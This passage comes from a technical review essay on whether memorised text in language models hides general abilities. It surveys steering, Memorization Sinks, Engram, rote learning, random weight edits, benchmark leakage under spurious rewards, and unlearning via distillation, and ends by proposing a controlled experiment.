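The matrix $M$ averages $hg^{\top}$ over memorised tokens, where $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the activations. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary on other tokens, so the constraint keeps the detector's response to those tokens small. The formulas as printed have the wrong sign because, to a first approximation, the correction lowers the error on memorised tokens, which would strengthen recitation. The program may use the opposite sign, or the method may work because pushing the activations hard in most directions stops recitation.

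The next table compares the method with BalancedSubnet, which deletes weights permanently. The first two models come from Sakarvadia and colleagues' tests with corrupted training data.

| Model | Unedited | BalancedSubnet | Gated steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mathematics model: recited / accuracy on new sequences | 34.6% / 97.0% | 0.7% / 92.0% | 0.0% / 97.0% |
| Small language model: recited / perplexity | 17.6% / 57.7 | 0.8% / 57.1 | 0.0% / 63.1 |
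| Pythia 2.8B: recited / perplexity | 52.9% / 21.8 | 5.9% / 31.5 | 6.9% / 28.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B: recited / perplexity | 89.3% / 19.5 | 86.7% / 17.2 | 7.0% / 29.2 |

On the mathematics model, gated steering removed all the recitation with almost no harm to the model, but accuracy didn't improve. Gated steering's lead over BalancedSubnet may be smaller than it appears in the table, since Sakarvadia and colleagues reported 96.1% accuracy for BalancedSubnet on this kind of task. Even with the gate, steering damaged the language models, raising perplexity by 30% in Pythia 2.8B and 50% in Pythia 6.9B.

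The fairest test of the gate compares the method with and without it. Both versions stopped all recitation, but the gated one had lower perplexity at every level of noise, so applying the correction selectively does less harm than applying it to every token.

Zhang and colleagues also claim to recover "latent generalization capabilities". After Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-0.6B were fine-tuned on GSM8K, moderate steering slightly improved their scores on test problems. The score was not the number of problems solved but log-likelihood, which measures how much probability the model gives to the reference text. Log-likelihood can improve when a model merely becomes less overconfident. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 99% in nine cases out of ten and 0.01% in the other. If steering changes these to 90% and 5%, the average log-likelihood rises from −0.93 to −0.39, but the model's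 first choice may still be right in only the same nine cases.

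## Can training keep memorised text apart from general abilities?

Weight edits and steering are meant to separate memorised text from general abilities after training, but ordinary training does nothing to keep them apart. If developers changed the training, they could choose where the model stores memorised text and would not have to search for it afterwards.

### Why repeated stories are hard to remove

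Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first tested how well memorised text can be removed after training. They trained a model with 344 million parameters on short, simple stories, using 20,000 stories once and 100 others 128 times each. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the 100 repeated stories. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons most responsible for the memorised text, and switched those neurons off.

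One method removed the random strings very effectively but was less effective on the ordinary stories. Both methods damaged the model's predictions on new text more when they targeted ordinary stories, probably because a story shares its vocabulary and grammar with other text, so the model can memorise it by adjusting mechanisms it already has. Experiments with random strings may therefore make removal look easier than it is for ordinary text.

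Ghosal and colleagues also prove, under strong assumptions, that training a simple linear network doesn't fully separate memorised text from general abilities, even when a solution that does so exists. Gradient descent in such a network finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and spreading a change over many weights keeps that sum small. Suppose a word's score has to rise by 1, ten features with a value of 1 are active, and their weights start at zero. Raising one weight by 1 adds 1 to the sum of squares, while raising all ten by 0.1 adds only $10\times0.1^2=0.1$. If nine of those features are also used for general language, removing the memorised text later means changing weights that the network uses for other text.

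Ghosal and colleagues tried to keep memorised text apart from general abilities by dividing a model's neurons into two groups. Repeated stories updated only the memorisation neurons, and all other text updated only the general neurons. Even before they removed any neurons, the model predicted new text worse than an ordinary model, because its general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the memorisation neurons made its predictions even worse.

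The second failure occurs because the memorisation neurons stay active while the model processes text they were never trained on. Suppose the right word needs a score of 5, and the memorisation neurons contribute 2. The general neurons then learn to supply the other 3, so deleting the memorisation neurons lowers the score to 3.

### Giving each text its own neurons

Memorization Sinks avoids both problems by letting all text train the general neurons and by keeping most of the memorisation neurons switched off at any one time. It works as follows:

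1. In every feed-forward layer, make most neurons shared, which means that they are active for all text. Set the rest aside as a pool of sinks. In the first experiment, 70% of the neurons were shared and 30% were sinks.
2. Give each document an identifier. In the larger experiments, this was a hash, a number that a program computes from the document's tokens.
3. Use the identifier to choose which sinks are active. A given document always switches on the same part of the pool (30% of it in the first experiment), and the other sinks stay off.
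4. Train as usual, so that each document updates the shared neurons and its own sinks.
5. After training, switch off the whole pool.

A layer in the first experiment had 4,096 of these neurons, of which about 2,870 were shared and 1,230 were sinks. Each document used about 370 of the sinks. There were far fewer sinks than documents, so documents had to use some of the same ones.

The method relies on a difference in how models learn and forget. Many documents contain the same general patterns, so training keeps strengthening those patterns. Only the return of a particular document strengthens the memory of its exact wording, and training on other documents in between partly erases it. Shared neurons suffer this erasure at every step, but a sink suffers it only when another document uses that sink. In simplified form, the memory left after $N$ steps is

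$$gk-\ell\,p\,(N-k),$$

where $k$ is the number of steps on the document itself, $g$ is the gain from each of them, and $\ell$ is the loss each time another document uses the same neurons. The share of other documents that use them, $p$, is 1 for shared neurons and 0.3 for sinks.

Suppose a document returns every 40 steps, with a gain of 1 when it appears and a loss of 0.02 on each step in between. Over one cycle, the shared neurons keep $1-39\times0.02=0.22$ of the new memory, while the sinks keep $1-0.3\times39\times0.02\approx0.77$. As the sinks get better at predicting the document, the remaining error shrinks, so training on the document changes the shared neurons less. Because any given sink is usually off, the shared neurons can't come to depend on it.

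### Separation without a gain in ability

Ordinary training reduced a model's error on the 100 repeated stories almost to zero. With Memorization Sinks, once the pool was turned off, the error on those stories was about 66% of the error of a model that had not memorised them. The error on new stories was about the same as after ordinary training.

Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, on 1 and 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a general pretraining dataset, and 5,000 repeated stories made up a small part. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the error on the repeated stories and the error on new ones. For example, if the error is 2 on new stories and close to 0 on memorised ones, closing half the gap raises the error on memorised stories to about 1. The typical probability of each correct token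 would then be 37%, compared with 14% in a new story, so the model would still predict the repeated stories much better than new ones. The researchers did not test whether the models could recite the stories, and left attempts to extract them for later work.

On new stories, models trained with this method matched ordinary models that had seen the same repetitions. Both did better than models that had seen each story only once, so this advantage came from the repetition. The method therefore lets developers repeat scarce, useful text while the model memorises less of its wording. The results give no sign that memorisation had been hiding an ability.

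The method also depends on recognising repeated documents. It still worked when 10% of them had the wrong identifier, but it isolated memorisation much less well at 50%. A hash of the whole document would also give a copy with one changed word a different identifier. A famous quotation inside thousands of different web pages would activate different sinks each time, so the shared neurons would probably learn it. They should also learn facts that many documents state, which could preserve the factual knowledge that Goodfire's edit damaged, but Ghosal and colleagues did not test this. Smaller models lost more general performance than larger ones.

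### Turning memorisation up

If memorisation crowds out generalisation, a model should get worse on new questions when training makes it memorise more. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, tested this by training groups of models that differed only in how strongly the training objective pushed them to fit their data. The objective mixes the usual error with a sharpened version:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{usual}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{sharp}}.$$

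The method computes the sharpened error by dividing the model's scores for all tokens by a temperature $\tau$, here 0.1, before turning them into probabilities. Training is ordinary at $\alpha=0$ and uses only the sharpened error at $\alpha=1$.

Take two possible tokens. If the correct one trails by 1 point, its usual probability is 27%, but after sharpening it is only 0.005%, so the error is much larger. The push on the correct token's score is

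$$\frac{1-p_\tau}{\tau},$$

where $p_\tau$ is its sharpened probability. That gives a push of about 10, compared with 0.73 in ordinary training. If the correct token leads by 1 point instead, the sharpened push is only 0.0005, compared with 0.27. Zhang and Emami explain their results by saying that sharpening strengthens predictions the model already favours, but by their own formula it acts mainly on tokens the model still gets wrong.

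They used six models, the smallest with 82 million parameters, and five multiple-choice or yes-or-no benchmarks. For each benchmark, they repeatedly mixed 50 questions with their answers into the training data and kept 950 others out. They trained each model three times at each of six values of $\alpha$.

Accuracy on the seen questions rose with $\alpha$ in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, with fitted increases of 3 to 38 percentage points from $\alpha=0$ to $\alpha=1$. The smallest increases amount to one or two questions out of 50, but it is unlikely that all 30 combinations rose by chance. Averaged over the benchmarks, the increase was about 10 points for the smallest model and 21 for the largest. Accuracy on the unseen questions hardly changed. For example, the smallest model went from 43.6% to 43.1% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

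This counts against the idea that any extra memorisation reduces generalisation. But the 50 questions take up some tens of kilobytes at most, whereas even the smallest model could hold about 37 megabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter, so the experiment can't show what happens when memorised text competes for scarce capacity. The answers were also correct, so memorising them could not teach the model a false pattern. And since $\alpha=0$ is ordinary training, which already causes memorisation, the experiment doesn't show whether memorising less than usual would help.

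The models' output did become less varied. When Zhang and Emami sampled ten continuations of the same prompt, the average overlap between their words rose from 0.37 at $\alpha=0$ to 0.53 at $\alpha=1$. Another of their results is hard to interpret. Memorisation normally widens the gap in perplexity between unseen and seen text, because it makes seen text easier to predict, but this gap shrank from 5.70 to 0.58, and they take that as a sign of stronger memorisation.

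### A cognitive core with a separate memory

Karpathy's proposal goes further than isolating recited passages. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he argued that pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills a network with knowledge, and it builds the general algorithms that let the network solve problems and learn from its prompt. He thinks the knowledge is "probably holding back the neural networks overall", because they rely on it too much in situations unlike anything on the internet. He wants to keep a cognitive core that has the algorithms but much less of the knowledge.

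In *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, an excerpt from the same interview, Karpathy gives the example of a program he wrote in an unusual style. AI coding models kept misreading it because they had memorised the usual ways of writing such code. This resembles the experiments in which models answered "Warsaw" even though the prompt gave London as the capital of Poland. But his example is an anecdote, so it doesn't show how often knowledge hinders a model more than it helps.

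Researchers have moved some knowledge into a separate part of a model, but they have not built a core without knowledge. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe Engram, a memory developed at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They argue that an ordinary transformer wastes computation on familiar phrases. One model, for instance, needed about six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales", representing first Wales as a country, then a royal title, and finally the person. A lookup table could supply that information in a single step.

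Engram works like this at each token:

1. Take the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. Use several hash functions to turn each of these short phrases into row numbers in a very large table. Two phrases may share a row under one function, but they are unlikely to share rows under all of them.
3. Fetch the lists of numbers in those rows, which the model has learned during training. From them, compute a key $k$ and a value $v$.
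4. Compare the key with the model's current activations $h$, and add the value to the residual stream in proportion to how well they match.

With $h$ and $k$ scaled to a standard size, the proportion is

$$a=\sigma\!\left(\frac{h\cdot k}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This gate lets the model ignore an entry that doesn't fit the context. In the trained model, the gate opened strongly at the ends of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". A short further step then combines the results from neighbouring tokens.

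The comparison model was a mixture of experts, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. To make room for the table, Cheng and colleagues cut the selectable experts per layer from 72 to 55 and used the freed 5.7 billion parameters for the table. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them for each token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. A third model had 18.5 billion parameters in its table and 39.5 billion in total.

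| Test | No separate memory | Engram, same size | Engram, larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
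| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Surprisingly, a memory for phrases helped more with reasoning than with recalling facts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the memory frees the early layers for other work. As evidence, they found that activations in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the comparison model. Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. The gain on HumanEval, for example, was five of 164 problems, and most of it disappeared with the larger table.

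These results support separating memory from computation, but not reducing memory, since the Engram models keep all their knowledge. In smaller models, Cheng and colleagues tried different ways of dividing the spare parameters, meaning those the model doesn't use for a given token, between the table and the experts. Performance was best when 20% to 25% went to the table and the rest to experts. It was worse with a much larger share in the table or with no table.

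They also switched the table off in the finished model, which comes closest to testing a core on its own. The model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. So the table held much of the factual knowledge, and the rest of the model could still answer questions about a text it was given. None of the results they report improved, but they left out more complex tasks, including the reasoning tests that matter most for Karpathy's idea, because the model had never trained without its table. A fairer test would train a model to work both with and without its memory, much as Memorization Sinks trains the shared neurons to work without most of the sinks.

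The table also doesn't cleanly separate memorisation from generalisation. It stores what usually goes with phrases of two or three tokens, but a recited novel or a rare fact may depend on a longer context and remain in the other weights. The table also holds some general knowledge of language, because common phrases are useful in new text.

### Facts learned by rote

Karpathy's argument assumes that stored knowledge gets in the way of flexible thinking. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found that a model can first learn facts in a meaningless form and later use them flexibly. Their training has two phases:

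1. The model memorises pairs of names joined by a meaningless symbol, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". There are 100 invented pairs for each of five relations, each relation has its own symbol, and the model goes through them 20 times.
2. The model trains briefly on some of the same pairs with a real question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" It has to infer that [X] meant "mother" and apply this to the pairs it has not seen with the question.

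The small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 36% of reworded questions correctly after the first phase. This rose to 76% after one pass through 50 facts per relation with a single wording, and to 93% with two wordings. The model also answered in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although the second phase was entirely in English. The result held for eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

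An answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens. The probability of giving the name immediately is a stricter measure. For facts left out of the second phase, that probability rose from 18% to 79% with the trained wording, but only from about 0% to 17% with new wordings. Accuracy therefore overstates how firmly the model had learned the meaning of the symbol.

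Wu and colleagues conclude that deeper memorisation leads to better generalisation. The table shows their results for 100 facts about authors, with one wording in the second phase.

| Passes in phase 1 | Facts in phase 2 | Recall with the symbol | Accuracy on new wordings | Probability of the right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 48% | 35% | 8% |
| 6 | 50 | 100% | 89% | 41% |
| 10 | 50 | 100% | 98% | 62% |
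| 20 | 50 | 100% | 98% | 69% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% | 76% | 36% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came before the model had fully learned the facts, and a model can't answer a reworded question about a fact it doesn't know. But the probability kept rising after recall reached 100%, so further repetition helped and, at the very least, did not harm generalisation. In the most striking result, shown in the last row, a single example was enough to give meaning to a symbol that linked 100 memorised pairs.

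The gains were smaller for reasoning. After the model had memorised who was whose mother, Wu and colleagues taught it the reverse relation for some of the pairs. Its accuracy on reversed questions about the other pairs rose from 0% to 26%. On questions that combine two facts, such as where someone's child studied, accuracy was 14% both without rote learning and after 15 passes of it, then 36% after 20. A multiple-choice version of the test showed no rise between 15 and 20 passes, so the evidence for this benefit is weak. With the facts in the prompt, the same model scored 100% on reversals and 95% on combined facts.

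Like the rare facts in Feldman's theory, these invented pairs follow no rule, so the model had to memorise them before it could answer new questions about them. The memorised pairs could also take on a second meaning. When Wu and colleagues trained the model to say that 50 of the mothers were abusing their children, it said the same of the other 50 and still answered the original question correctly.

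### Bringing whole memories back

The perfect score on reversals when the facts were in the prompt suggests another use for memory. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that models often generalise badly because they can't retrieve the original experience when a new task requires it. In psychology, latent learning means picking up information that isn't useful now but may be later. For example, rats that explored a maze when they weren't hungry could go straight to the food once they were.

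The reversal curse is a failure of this kind. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can say who taught Aristotle if the sentence is in the prompt, but usually not from memory, because training strengthened the fact only in the direction it appeared in.

Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers on thousands of invented relations and included the reverse of nearly all of them. Accuracy was close to zero on the 200 reversals they left out. They found the same failure with codebooks, which are lists that match one set of symbols to another. The models could recite a codebook, and could use any entry when the codebook was in the prompt. But they couldn't encode a message from memory using entries that had never appeared in an encoded message during training.

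The researchers then gave other models a store of past training documents. During both training and testing, they added the relevant document and some irrelevant ones to the prompt for each question. These models did very well on the missing reversals and codebook entries. Irrelevant documents alone gave no substantial benefit, so the gain did not come simply from longer prompts. In a maze, retrieval also helped an agent reach objects that had never been its target, although the agent still failed often.

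In these tests, a complete record of past text improved generalisation. This result conflicts with the idea that less memory makes a model more flexible, but it fits the other half of Karpathy's proposal, since the record is stored outside the weights. Karpathy compares knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection and text in the prompt to working memory.

A model also has to learn how to use what it retrieves. When the training documents no longer showed a relation and its reverse together, accuracy on the missing reversals was only about 12%, even with retrieval, and about 6% in the corresponding codebook test. Removing facts would therefore not be enough to produce a cognitive core, which would also need training text that teaches it to work from documents.

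In these experiments, the researchers always supplied a document that contained the answer. A real retrieval system has to find that document among millions, and may miss it if the question and the document use different words. Developers could avoid the search by adding reversed versions of facts to the training data, but they would have to guess which questions people will ask.

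## How can one tell whether an edit unlocked a hidden ability?

If an edit raises a model's score, the model may have had an ability that memorised material was hiding. But the researchers may also have tried hundreds of edits and kept one that scored well by chance, or the edit may have made the model better at recalling leaked answers. When the evidence comes from a probe instead of an edit, the probe itself may have learned the task. Suitable control experiments can distinguish these explanations, but most studies of memorisation have run only some of these controls.

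### Random edits can raise scores too

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, changed the weights of pretrained models at random and found that many of the altered copies did better on particular tasks. They added a random number to every weight:

$$\theta'=\theta+\sigma\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\varepsilon$ is a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve, and $\sigma$ sets their scale. With $\sigma=0.001$, about 95% of the weights move by less than 0.002. Gan and Isola tested 500 such edits on each of several Qwen2.5 models. None of the edited copies of the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, matched or beat the original on GSM8K, compared with 64% for the largest, with 32 billion.

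The copies that gained most on one task tended to lose on others. Gan and Isola therefore describe large models as surrounded by task specialists, and built RandOpt to find them. RandOpt makes 5,000 random edits, scores each on 200 examples of a task, keeps the best 50, and answers each new question by a vote among them. On Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, RandOpt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 10.8% to 63.6%.

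LASER also needed a different edit for each task, so one would expect such specialisation even from edits unrelated to memorisation.

Much of RandOpt's gain comes from the vote, whereas a weight edit such as LASER produces a single model, so RandOpt's best single copy is the fairer comparison. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the unedited Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 43.2%, the best single copy 48.5% and the vote 59.7%.

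Testing many edits and keeping the best can also inflate a score through luck. LASER's search of GPT-J covered 504 settings. Suppose 504 edits all leave a model's true accuracy at 70%. On 200 questions, each measured score has a standard error of 3.2 points, so if the scores varied independently, the best would be about 80%. Real edits leave many answers unchanged, so their scores are not independent and luck adds less than this, but it still raises the best score.

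Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, measured this effect with a search that uses earlier scores to choose the next edit. They ranked 200 edits of Qwen2.5-1.5B by their scores on the 200 GSM8K problems used for selection. Over most of the range, edits with higher selection scores were also more accurate on test problems. Near the top, the selection score rose from about 80% to 88% while test accuracy stayed at about 68%. On MATH-500, the search raised the selection score from 58.0% to 63.8%, but test accuracy fell from 41.0% to 40.4%.

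Testing on new questions, as Sharma and colleagues did with LASER, removes this kind of luck. It doesn't remove the real but unspecific benefit that Gan and Isola found, because a random edit that suits a task will also help on new questions of the same kind. The control for that is a random edit of equal size, chosen by the same search. Measure the size of an edit as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Noise of scale $\sigma$ on $D$ weights then has a typical size of

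$$\sigma\sqrt D.$$

A feed-forward matrix in GPT-J has 4,096 × 16,384 weights. To match an edit of size 41, the noise needs a scale of 41 divided by the square root of that number, which is 41/8,192, or about 0.005. The researcher then tries as many random edits of this matrix as there were settings in the original search, picks the best on the same selection questions, and compares it with the best targeted edit on new questions. If the targeted edit gains 9 points and the random one gains 8, removing memorisation can explain only about one point of the gain.

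The random search should also include weaker noise, because noise as large as a structured edit may damage the model so badly that the structured edit easily outperforms it. Each task also needs its own control. Cendra and colleagues tried 1,000 random edits of Qwen2.5-1.5B and raised the accuracy of a single copy on GSM8K from 61.5% to 66.1%, but found no improvement on MATH-500.

### Changing only the last step

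Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced RandOpt's gains and then got similar ones without changing any weights inside the model. They drew a random number for each token in the vocabulary and added it to that token's score at every step:

$$\ell'=\ell+\sigma\varepsilon.$$

The list $\ell$ holds the model's scores for all tokens, and $\varepsilon$ stays the same for every question. One copy of the model might slightly favour "therefore" over "so" and end up writing a different solution. Selection and voting then work as in RandOpt.

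With 1,000 candidates, this raised OLMo 3 7B Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3% on MATH-500, while random weight edits reached 74.7%. In a comparison with 5,000 candidates, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. A majority vote over answers sampled from the unedited model reached 77.7% on MATH-500. The unedited model could therefore already produce most of these correct answers, and there was little need to assume that specialist models were hidden among nearby weight settings. Dufour and colleagues tested language models with up to about 7 billion parameters and note that larger ones may behave differently.

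A fixed change to the output scores is also a useful control for edits aimed at memorisation. LASER changed the model's completion of "Madrid is located in" from "the" to "Spain", and a fixed penalty on the word "the" might do the same. If a fixed change to the scores matches the gain from a weight edit, the edit may only have changed which words the model prefers.

Label preferences need a separate check. In a task with ten classes of chemical reaction, the output biases scored 42.7% and the weight edits 39.4%, but the biases reached their score by choosing the most common class more often. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in each class, was 26.7% for the biases and 29.7% for the weight edits. In a two-label task, a model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however common that label is. Checking balanced accuracy would therefore quickly show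 whether GPT-J's apparent gain of more than 25 points on epistemic reasoning came from always giving the same answer.

Formatting can also account for a large part of a gain. Gan and Isola broke down the 86.7% accuracy that RandOpt reached with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems that the unedited model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong. Under strict scoring alone, all 31.3 points would have looked like better mathematics. Scoring every answer both strictly and leniently separates formatting gains from mathematical ones.

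### Better recall that looks like better reasoning

An intervention can also raise a score by strengthening memorisation. Reinforcement learning normally rewards correct answers, but earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training made the model better at retrieving test answers it had seen in pretraining.

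When shown only part of a MATH-500 question, the Qwen model could often complete the text and give the answer, whereas Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B showed no such effect. During training with wrong rewards, the Qwen model's perplexity on the answers fell while its perplexity on the full text rose. In the other two models, both perplexities rose.

To find the layers responsible, Yan and colleagues collected questions that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and treated these as leaked. They then restored the original feed-forward weights in some layers of the trained model. MinervaMath is a second mathematics test that they consider contaminated.

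| Version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500, leaked questions | MinervaMath, leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78% | 50% |
| After reinforcement learning | 98% | 88% |
| After, with original layers 18–20 | 86% | 72% |
| After, with original layers 21–22 | 92% | 78% |

Putting back three of the 28 layers removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval and that later layers adapt to it. But the model's 78% score in the first row of the table is odd, since the questions were chosen because it had got them wrong. It could probably solve many of them on another attempt, even without a leaked answer.

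Their main control is LiveMathBench, a test they consider free of leaks. They report that accuracy on it stayed at 70% whichever layers they put back, and infer that the layers hold leaked answers rather than general reasoning. This is the right comparison, but the result is hard to interpret. They also report that the trained model scored 21% on 100 LiveMathBench problems, so the 70% probably refers to a selected subset. Putting layers back affected the problems the model had solved all along more than the newly solved ones, the reverse of the pattern on the contaminated tests, so the layers may also matter for some ordinary reasoning.

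Yan and colleagues also built an intervention that halves the activations of 50 neurons only when a probe at layer 19 detects a likely leak. On 128 newly solved MATH-500 questions, the probe triggered the intervention 79 times, and the model lost 19 correct answers. On LiveMathBench, the probe never triggered the intervention, so accuracy could not change. This result is evidence that the probe detects leaks, but not that the intervention leaves reasoning intact.

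If a test's answers leaked into the model's training data, an edit that strengthens recall may look like a gain in reasoning, and one that weakens recall may lower the score even if the model now reasons better. Researchers can avoid this by using problems written after the training data were collected, or familiar problems with new numbers, such as the GSM-Symbolic set that Hong and colleagues used for steering. Checking first whether the model can complete partial questions can reveal leaks that the problems' publication date doesn't.

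### What probes find in untrained networks

When a probe on a network's activations is more accurate than the network itself, the extra accuracy may come from the probe. For example, Ketha and Ramaswamy's angle probe scored well above chance on untrained networks. With high label corruption, the probe on the early layers of an untrained ResNet-18 was even more accurate than the network itself ever was during training.

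Such a probe can work on an untrained layer because the layer still produces similar activations for similar pictures. The probe learns from the labels which activations go with which class. Those early layers have 16,384 activations each, and the probe generally did best in the widest layers. Belkin and colleagues' digit classifier, which learned from fixed random features, worked for a similar reason.

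In the earlier example, the network had 40% accuracy and the probe had 70%. If the same probe scores 55% on an untrained copy of the network, at most 15 of the 30 extra points are evidence of something the network learned. If it also scores 70% on the untrained copy, the gap is not evidence that training produced an ability that memorisation then hid.

The baseline does not rule out the weaker claim that the trained network's final step makes poor use of its activations. Ketha and Ramaswamy support this claim by replacing the final weights, but the same replacement could raise an untrained network above chance, so their experiment needs the untrained comparison too.

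The random-weights baseline also matters less for methods that fit no new classifier. *Reason to Rote* used the logit lens, which relies on the model's own output step, to recover the correct sums, and this would not work on a model with random weights.

### Forgotten text that noise brings back

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) found that a model can fail to recite a passage at one stage of ordinary pretraining and still have it in its weights. They studied passages that appeared only once in the training data and were too irregular to compress well. They prompted checkpoints of Pythia 1B with the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn the model's 64-token continuation into the real one.

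Some passages seemed absent at one checkpoint and came back at a later one, although the model had not seen them again. Duan and colleagues picked passages for which the model's continuation needed more than 50 edits to match the original after 10,000 training steps, but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000. They then made 200 copies of the early checkpoint and added random noise with a scale of 0.002 to all the weights of each copy. Among the 200 continuations, the one closest to the original was often about as good as the later checkpoint's.

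Luck in the search can't explain the recoveries, because the same 200 attempts produced neither the passages that the model never memorised nor those it had not yet seen. Sampling 200 continuations from the unedited checkpoint at each of four levels of randomness did not reliably recover the hidden passages.

The claim that a single exposure was enough is less certain. The filter removed passages that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other text, but it could have missed looser copies. One printed example is an automatic message from an Ubuntu help channel, which probably appears in the data in many slightly different forms. Such repetition would affect how the model learned the message, but not whether noise could reveal it.

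The noise was about as strong as in RandOpt, which used scales from 0.001 to 0.003. A random edit may therefore raise a benchmark score by bringing back a leaked answer, so even the random control must be tested on uncontaminated problems.

The hidden passages also had a much lower prediction error than passages the model had not memorised, so researchers can detect them without adding noise, by measuring the probability the model gives the real text.

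### Suppressed skills that return with training

Further training is another way to test whether an ability remains after an edit. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to test unlearning, which is training a model to lose a particular skill or piece of knowledge. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second on the English text alone. The second model shows how a model would perform if Korean had been removed perfectly.

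Lee and colleagues then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. This is stricter unlearning than any practical method can achieve, because normally nobody has a model that never learned the skill to copy from. Yet when they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A similar experiment on removing multiplication and division gave the same result. So a network can keep much of what supports a skill even when its outputs closely match those of a network that never had it.

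By contrast, a network with new random weights that was trained to copy the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Training one model on another's predictions is called distillation. Lee and colleagues found that it also helped with practical unlearning methods. When they suppressed the skill in the original model and then distilled that model into a fresh one, the fresh model recovered the skill much more slowly.

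Distilling into a fresh network costs almost as much as training a new model. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also started from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give $0.4\times0.8+0.06\times0.5=0.35$. Distillation then repairs the damage. More damage takes more training to repair but leaves less of the suppressed skill. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining needed.

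These models were small, and a language is much broader than a memorised passage, so the finding may not carry over. If it does, developers could make the suppression of recitation more durable by distilling the edited model into a fresh one. They would have to bring out any hidden ability first, because the fresh model learns only from the old one's outputs and would mostly miss any ability that doesn't affect them.

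### A test that separates the explanations

Researchers could combine all of these controls in one experiment, using an open model with about a billion parameters:

1. **Train a noisy copy and a clean copy.** Take one checkpoint and continue training it on two versions of the same text. In the noisy version, add false answers to problems from four kinds of task, and repeat them until the model memorises them. Leave these items out of the clean version. The clean copy is the ceiling, since an edit can remove false answers but can't supply the true ones. If the noisy copy does as well as the clean one on new problems, stop there, because the memorised answers aren't hiding anything.
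2. **Choose the settings on separate tasks.** Use two of the four tasks to decide which layers to edit and how strongly, and measure the result on the other two. An edit that only fixes the answer format of one task, or favours its most common label, is then less likely to pass.
3. **Run a matched random search.** Give random edits the same matrices, the same number of attempts and the same selection questions, and allow sizes up to that of the real edit. Add a search over fixed output biases.
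4. **Test on newly generated problems.** Score them strictly and leniently, and report balanced accuracy where there are fixed labels. Also check whether the correct answer was detectable in the noisy copy's activations on the problems that the edit corrects, with an untrained network as the baseline for any probe.
5. **Check for relearning.** Retrain the edited model on half of the false answers and see whether the other half return. Do the same with the clean copy, which has none to recover.

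The share of the lost ability that the targeted edit recovers, beyond what a random search achieves, is

$$\frac{A_{\text{edit}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{noisy}}},$$

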